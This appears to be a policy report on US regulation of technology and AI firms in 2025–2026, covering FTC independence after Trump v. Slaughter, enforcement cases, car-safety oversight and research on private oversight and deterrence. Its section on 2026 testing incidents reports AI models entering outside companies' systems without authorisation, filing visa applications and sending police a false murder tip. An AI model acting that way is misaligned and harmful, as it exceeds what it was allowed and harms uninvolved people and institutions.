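The case was still undecided when Ferguson and Meador appeared before the Senate commerce committee on April 15, 2026. In their written testimony, they repeatedly called the agency the "Trump-Vance FTC". Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked Ferguson whether Trump was his boss, and Ferguson answered that his boss was the American people. He told Kim that nobody in the administration had asked him to take up or drop a case, or to decide one in a particular way. Asked what he would do if Trump gave such an instruction, he said he followed the president's lawful orders.

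Senator Ed Markey, also a Democrat, asked whether Ferguson had ever discussed a specific investigation, merger review or enforcement decision with anyone at the White House. Ferguson said he had discussed "policy questions" before the FTC with the relevant advisers, as he was obliged to do, and would not repeat conversations with Trump. Markey asked again about pending cases and got the same answer. Ferguson did not deny either time that such discussions happen. This doesn't contradict what he told Kim, since officials can discuss a case without giving orders about it.

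Markey accused Ferguson of acting as the president's "political enforcer" and held up the FTC's report on more than six million consumer complaints from 2024. Markey said none of them mentioned gender-affirming care, which the agency had made a target. Ferguson replied that thousands of people had complained when the FTC asked for comments on the subject. An agency that invites complaints about a topic can expect to receive some, so the exchange shows how the FTC's priorities have changed but not who chose them.

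When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked, both commissioners said they would accept being fired by a Democratic president in 2029. Ferguson had served under Biden, who appointed him to a Republican seat, and had published dozens of dissents in that role. He agreed that Biden could have removed him too.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not stop a president from dismissing FTC commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same clause of the FTC Act after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

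Chief Justice John Roberts based his reasoning on the first line of Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. He argued that presidents need subordinates to carry out the laws, and can answer for those subordinates only if they can remove them. He also cited the First Congress, which accepted after debate in 1789 that the president could dismiss department heads. The Court had avoided this conclusion in 1935 by classifying the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC enforces about 80 statutes by writing rules, deciding cases and suing companies, and that all of this is executive power.

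Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. The Constitution does not mention the removal of executive officers at a president's discretion. Sotomayor argued that the 1789 debate settled only that a president could dismiss officials when Congress had set no conditions, and left open whether Congress could set them. Congress had set such conditions for commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had agreed to them. The dissenters did not accept that the FTC had outgrown the precedent, because the agency could already investigate, make rules and bring cases in 1935.

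Roberts also argued that if Congress needed only a reasonable purpose for shielding officials, it could take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had had 90 years to try something of the kind and had not done so. She thought the majority's exceptions were arbitrary. Roberts had left room for the Federal Reserve, because it resembles the early national banks, and for specialist courts such as the Tax Court. In a separate ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a proper chance to contest her dismissal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

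The decision affects many other regulators. Trump had also fired Democrats at agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The statutes that created the FCC and the SEC never expressly limited dismissals. Members of both agencies had relied on fixed terms, custom and a general belief that the 1935 precedent protected them.

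The FTC kept all its powers, which made Justice Neil Gorsuch uneasy even though he agreed with the result. Congress had given independent agencies broad authority to make rules and decide disputes, partly because no president controlled them, and now the president controls that authority as well. Gorsuch wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and the judiciary. Sotomayor would have kept the old arrangement, and doubted that Congress could now take the powers back, since a president can veto the bill.

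### Who should control a regulator?

Supporters of presidential control argue that it makes the FTC accountable to voters. Nobody elects FTC commissioners, and their seven-year terms can outlast the president who appointed them. If the FTC answers to the White House, people who dislike its decisions know whom to vote against. Roberts added that a commission shielded from the president is still exposed to politics, because it becomes more dependent on Congress. He quoted Kagan, who had made a similar point as a law professor in 2001.

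Independence can also protect an unsuitable commissioner. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former Republican congressman with close ties to the north-western timber industry, which an earlier FTC investigation had embarrassed. Gorsuch used this history to mock the idea that commissioners were neutral experts. And a president can push a slow agency to act. Ferguson told senators that an executive order from Trump was one reason the FTC had begun its first contested lawsuits under a 2016 law against ticket-buying bots.

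Opponents worry more about individual cases than about a president's announced policies. Sotomayor warned that agencies without protection could target a president's enemies and favour allies. A president would not need to give an order, because a chairman who wants to keep the job can guess which companies to leave alone. Cantwell complained that the FTC had dropped a pricing case against Pepsi shortly after the company made a large contribution to Trump. Markey accused the agency of investigating Trump's enemies. These are allegations, and the timing of the Pepsi decision does not prove a motive, since the agency may have thought the case was weak.

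Outsiders would struggle to find out, because voters rarely hear when the FTC closes a confidential investigation. Commissioners from the other party could read the files and publish a dissent, as Ferguson did under Biden. The accountability argument is therefore convincing for rules and public priorities, but much weaker for a decision to drop a single case. A second-term president, who cannot run again, has even less to fear from voters.

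### Capacity and political direction

An agency's capacity is what its staff, money and legal powers let it do, and political direction is about who decides how to use them. Even an agency with little capacity can put heavy pressure on a company that needs its permission for something.

A company facing an enforcement case usually carries on as before while the agency builds its case, but a company that needs an agency's approval is hurt by delay. Paramount's $111 billion bid for Warner Bros. Discovery needed the FCC's approval because Paramount owns 28 local television stations. From October 1, 2026, every 90 days of delay would cost Paramount roughly $650 million, according to Michigan Public's *States sue to stop Paramount-Warner Bros blockbuster merger*. At that rate, two months of delay would cost Paramount more than the FCC spends in a year.

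The FCC must decide whether a transfer of licences serves the public interest, a standard that gives its members wide discretion. The recent court decisions hardly restrain them here, because a company that accepts conditions to save its deal has no reason to challenge them in court. Skydance was in that position when it promised the FCC an ombudsman for CBS News. The FTC has less leverage over mergers, because it can delay a deal but needs a court to block it if the companies refuse to abandon it.

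Officials can also help a company by waiving their veto. Trump has repeatedly praised Larry and David Ellison, who control Paramount. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, said in March that Paramount's deal with Warner was good and should go through quickly. The Justice Department approved it in June after an eight-month review. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials had hurried the approval through before career lawyers could intervene, which the department's outgoing antitrust chief denied. In July a dozen states sued to stop the merger. The states had no veto, so they needed the staff and money to fight it in court. California's attorney general had hired extra lawyers, some from the Justice Department, and obtained new state money for competition cases.

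It is harder to tell why an agency has been lenient. In a statement to the April hearing, Slaughter criticised an FTC settlement with the dating services Match and OkCupid, which according to Cantwell had deceived customers and violated their privacy. The companies paid no refunds or penalties and only had to avoid deceiving people in future. Slaughter blamed the commissioners' choices. But under Section 5, even determined commissioners would have had only a slow way to get refunds and normally could not have sought a fine for a first offence. Limited legal powers would not explain a decision to reopen and relax an existing order, because the FTC already has the power to enforce its orders.

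## What federal agencies have done about AI and technology firms since 2025

On December 22, 2025, the FTC reopened and cancelled its own order restricting Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. Three months earlier, it had won $2.5 billion from Amazon. The table lists these and the other main federal matters involving AI and technology firms since the start of 2025. Several of them began under President Biden.

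| Date | Agency | Company and allegation or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | FTC | DoNotPay: false claims for an "AI lawyer" | Final order with a payment, a notice to past subscribers and a ban on such claims |
| September 2025 | FTC | Seven companies: effects of AI chatbots on children (a study, with no allegation) | Compulsory orders for information |
| September 2025 | FTC | Amazon: enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and obstructing cancellation | $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds |
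| October 2025 | NHTSA | Tesla: cars breaking traffic laws while using its driver-assistance software | Investigation opened |
| October 2025 | NHTSA | Waymo: self-driving cars passing stopped school buses | Software recall in December 2025 |
| November 2025 | FTC | Meta: keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won in the district court; the FTC appealed |
| December 2025 | FTC | Rytr: supplying a tool for fake reviews | FTC cancelled its 2024 order |
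| January 2026 | FTC | Large technology firms: hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying it | Chairman said the agency would look at such deals |
| May 2026 | FTC | Twelve "nudify" companies: no process for removing intimate images | Warning letters |
| August 2026 | Justice Department, after an FTC referral | TikTok: collecting children's data without parents' consent | $300 million, and a further $100 million on a condition |
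| Filed in 2023 | FTC | Amazon: unlawfully protecting a monopoly in online retail | Judge set a trial for February 2027 |

### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

The FTC sued Rytr in September 2024 over a feature called "Testimonial & Review". According to the complaint, a user could type in very little and get a customer review with details that had "no relation to the user's input". The agency argued that the feature had almost no legitimate use and would fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews.

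In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its final orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC then cancelled its consent order against the AI company Rytr, the first company to benefit from the plan, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. FTC commissioners Ferguson and Meador concluded that the complaint against Rytr had never described a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported. FTC rules allow the agency to reopen a final order when the public interest warrants it, Alston & Bird explains, and Rytr consented.

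Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency should not condemn a technology merely because someone might misuse it. Proskauer adds that the complaint against Rytr did not adequately connect the company's tool to posted reviews, to harmed customers, or to any deception in which the company knowingly took part. That is a serious weakness in a case about consumer harm, because any program that writes fluent text can write a fake review.

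But most such programs don't have a feature made for the purpose. If the FTC has to wait for proof of harm, its lawyers must find fake reviews on other companies' websites and trace them to the software that generated them. By then, customers would already have relied on the reviews.

Ferguson had already voted against the case in 2024, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence of White House control. The FTC cited the president's plan when it announced the cancellation, but Ferguson would probably have wanted to drop the order without being told to.

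The FTC has not given up on AI cases either. Its order against DoNotPay became final in February 2025, after Ferguson became chairman. Proskauer calls the general approach "less retreat than triage". The FTC is much less likely to act against a company whose customers use its AI to deceive others than against one that lies about what its AI can do.

### Large settlements from older cases

The Amazon settlement is the FTC's best evidence that a small agency can still make a very large company pay. But the agency sued in June 2023, under Lina Khan, and Amazon settled more than two years later, just after the trial began. Customers who had struggled to cancel Prime before 2023 waited even longer for a refund.

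The TikTok case is similar. A 2024 complaint alleged that the company had collected personal information from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent, in violation of the federal children's privacy law and a 2019 consent order. The Justice Department announced a settlement on August 21, 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (August 25, 2026). The company agreed to pay $300 million and will owe another $100 million when a court cancels an earlier decree against its predecessor.

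Both cases relied on laws more specific than Section 5. An AI company that harms its customers in a new way may not have broken any such specific law, so these settlements are weak evidence of how well the FTC would do against such a company.

The same newsletter lists two smaller FTC settlements from August 2026, with a car dealership and a bill payment company, and both also closed complaints from 2024. But the agency can evidently act within days against a familiar kind of fraud. In a new case the newsletter includes, the FTC sued a credit repair business on August 3, and the next day a judge granted a temporary restraining order and froze the company's assets.

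### Mergers, monopolies and hiring deals

Delay hurt the FTC more in its case against Meta. The FTC sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. Because Section 13(b) does not cover past violations, the FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial. By then TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users' time, and Boasberg found that Meta did not have a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

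The courts caused only part of the delay, because the FTC had let both purchases go ahead. A faster case might still have lost. But when a case takes five years to reach judgment, the judge has to assess a market that has changed since the regulator filed its complaint.

Large companies may be able to avoid merger review by hiring an AI start-up's founders and most of its engineers and licensing its technology, instead of buying the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in 2024. Because the start-up continues to exist, at least on paper, the companies may not have to notify regulators or wait before going ahead. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would look at whether companies were using these deals to escape review. That gives companies some reason for caution, but much less than a lawsuit would.

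The FTC has lost some of the information it used to get about ordinary mergers. In 2024 it expanded the form that merging companies must file, the biggest change to the form in nearly 30 years. A federal court in Texas struck down the expansion in 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Proskauer. The FTC is appealing, and in March it asked for public comments in case it has to write a new form.

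### Chatbots and intimate images

In September 2025 the FTC used Section 6(b) to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. This is the closest the FTC has come to examining AI products before it has a case to bring. But by then chatbots were already popular with teenagers, and bereaved parents had sued some of the companies that make them. A Section 6(b) study can inform later enforcement, but it doesn't require a company to change anything.

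The Take It Down Act gave the FTC much more power over intimate images by letting it seek civil penalties for a first offence. The FTC opened a complaints website when the removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The week before, it had sent reminders to platforms including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

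A day after the duty took effect, the FTC warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. The companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, and the FTC said they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It also told them that its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

In its late-September notice *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC was still asking victims to come forward. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the new duty by then. Four months is a short time for a federal investigation, and some of the companies may have complied after the warning. But Congress gave platforms 48 hours to remove these images because they spread quickly, and a case that takes two years would be little help to the people in them.

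### Cars that must report their crashes

NHTSA has an advantage over the FTC because it doesn't depend on a carmaker's goodwill to hear about a serious crash. Under an order it first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance software, usually within days, and the agency can seek penalties from those that don't.

NHTSA still relies on others to report dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October 2025, it opened an investigation of Waymo after a video showed one of the company's driverless cars going around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 similar cases that school year. Waymo recalled its software in December, which was quick by federal standards, but children had been at risk for months.

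The same month, NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Customers had been using versions of the software on public roads for years.

### The 2026 testing incidents

During the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing. Anthropic was the first, disclosing three incidents in late July, each involving a different organisation (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). It revealed a fourth in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).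 The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The public knows about these incidents largely because the developers chose to disclose or confirm them. No federal agency has said it detected one first, and none is known to have penalised a developer for any of them.

The next disclosure was that one of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on October 8. The company published an account the next evening without naming the systems involved. The department had not processed the applications, and an official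 said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. But the department had held the first application for about five months, apparently without knowing where it came from.

In July, another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. A detective who had taken the tip seriously could have spent those two months pursuing an innocent person.

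For most of the delay, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A duty to report immediately would have shortened only the period between discovery in late September and notification in October. To find out sooner, the company would have had to monitor its tests more closely, and no federal regulator was responsible for checking whether it did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House had already changed its approach before the visa applications came to light. On September 29 it unveiled an accord with leading AI developers and an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

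In early October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

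The visa applications prompted what Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the task force's first "action". On October 9 its leaders declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They said this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalty companies might face for ignoring it.

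The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, they end in mid-February 2027. Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, three federal agencies published advice on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this advice is voluntary too.

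Congress has not given the task force any power to fine a company or demand its records, but its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson, one of its co-chairs, can have the FTC investigate a company for deception. The Pentagon can move its contracts to other companies. The Commerce Department showed with its letter to Anthropic in June that the government can force a company's best models off the market within hours. None of these powers is well suited to punishing a late report. A company that takes two weeks to tell the State Department about some bogus forms has not obviously deceived a consumer, and forcing its main product off the market would be far out of proportion.

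The administration has suggested that lawsuits can take the place of regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who should pay when a model causes damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt US law clearly covers an AI system that acts against its instructions. A more basic difficulty is that people can sue only if they know what happened, and can usually recover money only if they have lost something. The State Department did not process the visa forms and the police system discarded the tip, so neither would have had much to claim.

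By November the task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that used AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters. A less reliable account, on the blog of the software company Emergent, says officials urged agencies to limit the liability of AI developers that report incidents, so it is unclear whether developers would receive this protection. Limiting liability would make sense in one respect, because companies that expect to be punished for reporting problems have a reason not to look hard for them. But it would also make the October warning less credible.

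At the end of November, seven weeks after the task force called disclosure compulsory, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### Are the agencies too late?

The FTC defends its record mainly by pointing to results. In April 2026, it told senators that two companies had agreed to pay a total of $145 million over unwanted robocalls about health insurance. Complaints about unwanted calls had fallen by more than 52% since 2021, and the FTC gave its own enforcement much of the credit. Enforcement probably helped, but phone companies also block more calls than they used to, and people may have stopped bothering to complain.

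These benefits are real, and the Amazon settlement is evidence against critics' claim that the agency is powerless. The case for restraint is also reasonable. A regulator that punishes a product for what someone might do with it can easily ban something useful, and it may lose in court. Small companies like Rytr are especially likely to accept a bad order because they can't afford to fight it.

The criticism that agencies act too late is still largely right for technology firms. The FTC's two largest recoveries in the table came from complaints filed in 2023 and 2024 about even earlier conduct, and its case against Meta failed partly because the market had changed. Restraint adds to the delay when a product is new, because the agency is choosing to wait for evidence of harm.

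Agencies' dependence on companies for information is less damning, because every regulator depends on them to some extent. NHTSA, for example, gets its crash reports from the companies whose cars crashed. But a carmaker that hides a reportable crash breaks a legal duty, while an AI developer that kept quiet about an incident in 2026 would mostly have risked its reputation. Anthropic attracted more criticism than companies that disclosed less or never checked.

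The government could get more of this information without waiting for Congress. Ferguson could send the leading AI developers a Section 6(b) order like the one on chatbots, asking what their models had done during tests and when the companies found out. A company that failed to comply would face daily penalties. There is no public sign that he has sent such an order.

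## Why private oversight depends on the threat of enforcement

An ombudsman or an outside assessor can tell a company that it is breaking the law, but usually can't make it stop. Whether the company listens depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Research, mostly on older industries such as chemicals and nuclear power, suggests that private oversight works best when a capable public regulator backs it up.

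### The arithmetic of deterrence

The simplest model treats a company as a gambler who knows the odds. The company obeys a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the rule, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance of getting caught and having to pay.

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking a rule, and the penalty is $500 million. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $150 million, so the company obeys. With a 15% chance, the expected penalty is only $75 million, and breaking the rule brings an average profit of $25 million, even though the law hasn't changed. To deter the company at 15%, the government would have to raise the penalty above about $667 million.

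The chance of getting caught depends on whether the regulator learns of a breach and then acts on it. Suppose the FTC would learn of 60% of such breaches and successfully pursue half of those. The chance of getting caught would be 30%. If the FTC lost so many lawyers that it could successfully pursue only a quarter of the breaches it learned about, the chance would fall to 15%.

A private overseer can help detect breaches. If an assessor found every breach and reported it to the understaffed FTC, the company's chance of paying a penalty would rise from 15% to 25%. The expected penalty would then be $125 million, enough to make the company comply again. But if the FTC never acted, the expected penalty would be zero however many breaches the assessor found.

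The formula leaves out other reasons to comply. A company that breaks the law may lose customers and staff, and people it has harmed may sue. Many managers obey rules because they think they should. The formula also leaves out delay, which weakens deterrence. A fine that arrives five years later matters less to the company, and the executive who took the risk may have left by then. For a first breach of Section 5, the FTC usually can't get a fine at all, so compliance has to depend mostly on reputation, conscience and private lawsuits.

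### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely start with the maximum penalty, and Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that they shouldn't. Their book proposes a pyramid of responses. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution. At the top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up the pyramid only when the company resists, and moves back down when it cooperates.

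A regulator's moderate penalties matter as much as its most severe ones. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. That is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore the threat. A company may also drag out negotiations if delay has no consequences, but it has less reason to do so if each refusal brings a heavier penalty.

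A second pyramid applies to whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom. Above that is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules but the government approves them and steps in if the companies fail to enforce them. The levels above that are ordinary government regulation, with less discretion at each level about whether to punish. An industry has a reason to make its own rules work if it expects stricter regulation when those rules fail. They wrote that removing the tops of the pyramids therefore leaves "less prospect of self-regulation".

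A credible regulator also strengthens people inside a company who already want to comply. Braithwaite often saw safety directors at coal mines tell an inspector privately that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would do so if the inspector insisted. An ombudsman or an internal safety team could use a regulator in the same way, if head office takes the regulator seriously.

The pyramid is hard to test. Ayres and Braithwaite cited a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but conceded that the data could not show how effective those agencies were. A regulator also needs enough staff in the right places to move up to stronger sanctions. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) discusses a government department whose inflexible use of staff and resources made it harder to adjust its inspections.

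The FTC cannot revoke a company's licence, the penalty at the top of the enforcement pyramid, and it cannot impose fines, the middle level, for most first offences. The gap is wider for advanced AI models, where there are few options between a voluntary request and an order that takes a model off the market.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to have their emissions measured by outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, too little to pay for proper measurements at most plants.

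In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants to the new system for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings without warning, so auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

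Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors, and the old system's problem was mainly its incentives.

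The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator already had these powers before the new auditors raised the chance of getting caught.

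Since the researchers changed everything at once, they could not tell how much random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses each contributed. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries. The evidence is still unusually strong, and it is relevant to many arrangements in which a company pays the person checking it, including the privacy assessments that the FTC requires in some settlements.

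### Promises without penalties

American chemical companies tried to improve their conduct without outside auditors or explicit penalties. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.

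*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using federal pollution reports for 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly.

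The second finding is less secure than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between individual companies or plants, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depended largely on the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox therefore did not firmly conclude that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but they found no sign that it had helped. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could easily have looked successful without a comparison between members and non-members.

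Companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining, because membership made them look more like other companies. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

Later research is divided. In a review, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that credit voluntary programmes with cutting pollution and others that find them useless or worse. They put a larger study of Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013), in the second group. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that companies have a stronger selfish motive to follow the code on safety,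 because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on their neighbours.

Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so the early findings do not describe the current programme. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

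Under a different bargain, the Environmental Protection Agency can lower penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Toffel and Short's working paper on this programme, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. However, Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reported that the researchers found this benefit at plants with clean records but no evidence of it at plants with poor ones. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the plants that had volunteered, which is a sensible use of inspectors if those plants have clean records but dangerous if they don't.

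Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which plants kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants with a history of violations were significantly less likely to do so. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. The last finding complicates the deterrence formula, in which a bigger threat is always better. It fits the pyramid fairly well, because a regulator at the base is supposed to persuade a company that knows harsher penalties lie higher up. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement.

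### Nuclear plants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. By early 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Ellis, the institute's chief at the time, gave a presentation on its methods that listed numerical grades, confidential reports, pressure from other companies and an effect on insurance rates. A poor grade can therefore cost a plant money without government action.

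In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a central part in transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the companies' shared interest in preventing accidents, since a serious one at any company could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate, and King and Lenox considered why the nuclear industry seemed to have done better. It had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to give the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

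This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because there was no similar group of American reactors without INPO. The NRC's own rules and the operators' growing experience may explain some of the improvement. But people who wanted to copy the institute did not think it could work alone. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

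In September 2026 the NRC proposed to overhaul its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order directing it to focus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. If the NRC becomes much less demanding, the industry will find out how much INPO's influence depended on a demanding regulator.

Aviation is a more discouraging example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed some employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf, because the manufacturers have far more engineers. Boeing paid and managed the employees who checked much of the 737 MAX's design for the FAA. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed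 346 people.

The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. It also found that some employees working on the FAA's behalf had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. Congress responded that year by giving the FAA more control over who could do this work and making it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

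The FAA could have imposed a severe penalty by refusing to certify the aircraft, which Boeing badly wanted to sell. But the agency lacked an independent view of the software because it had left too much of the checking to people whose careers depended on Boeing. INPO also borrows staff from nuclear companies, but it sends them to inspect other companies' plants, and the NRC has its own inspectors.

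Boeing's case also shows a limit of the deterrence formula. The two crashes cost the company many billions of dollars and grounded the aircraft around the world, and no plausible fine would have given it a stronger reason to avoid them. The formula applies to a company that weighs a known violation against a known penalty. A company that has persuaded itself that its product is safe doesn't make that calculation, so someone outside must look for the mistake.

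### When the regulator is weak

It is therefore hard for a private overseer to make up for a weak regulator. INPO and the Gujarat auditors added information to a system in which a public authority could shut down a plant. Responsible Care relied less on public enforcement, and it did little measurable good for pollution in its early years. A private substitute may even make matters worse if officials inspect less because it exists, since the company then has a reassuring label and a lower chance of getting caught.

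A weak regulator is still more useful than none. In the earlier example, a perfect assessor restored deterrence even though the FTC could pursue only a quarter of the breaches it knew about. The assessor would save the agency's scarce staff the most time by giving them documents they could use in court, while an overseer whose findings stay inside the company saves them no time.

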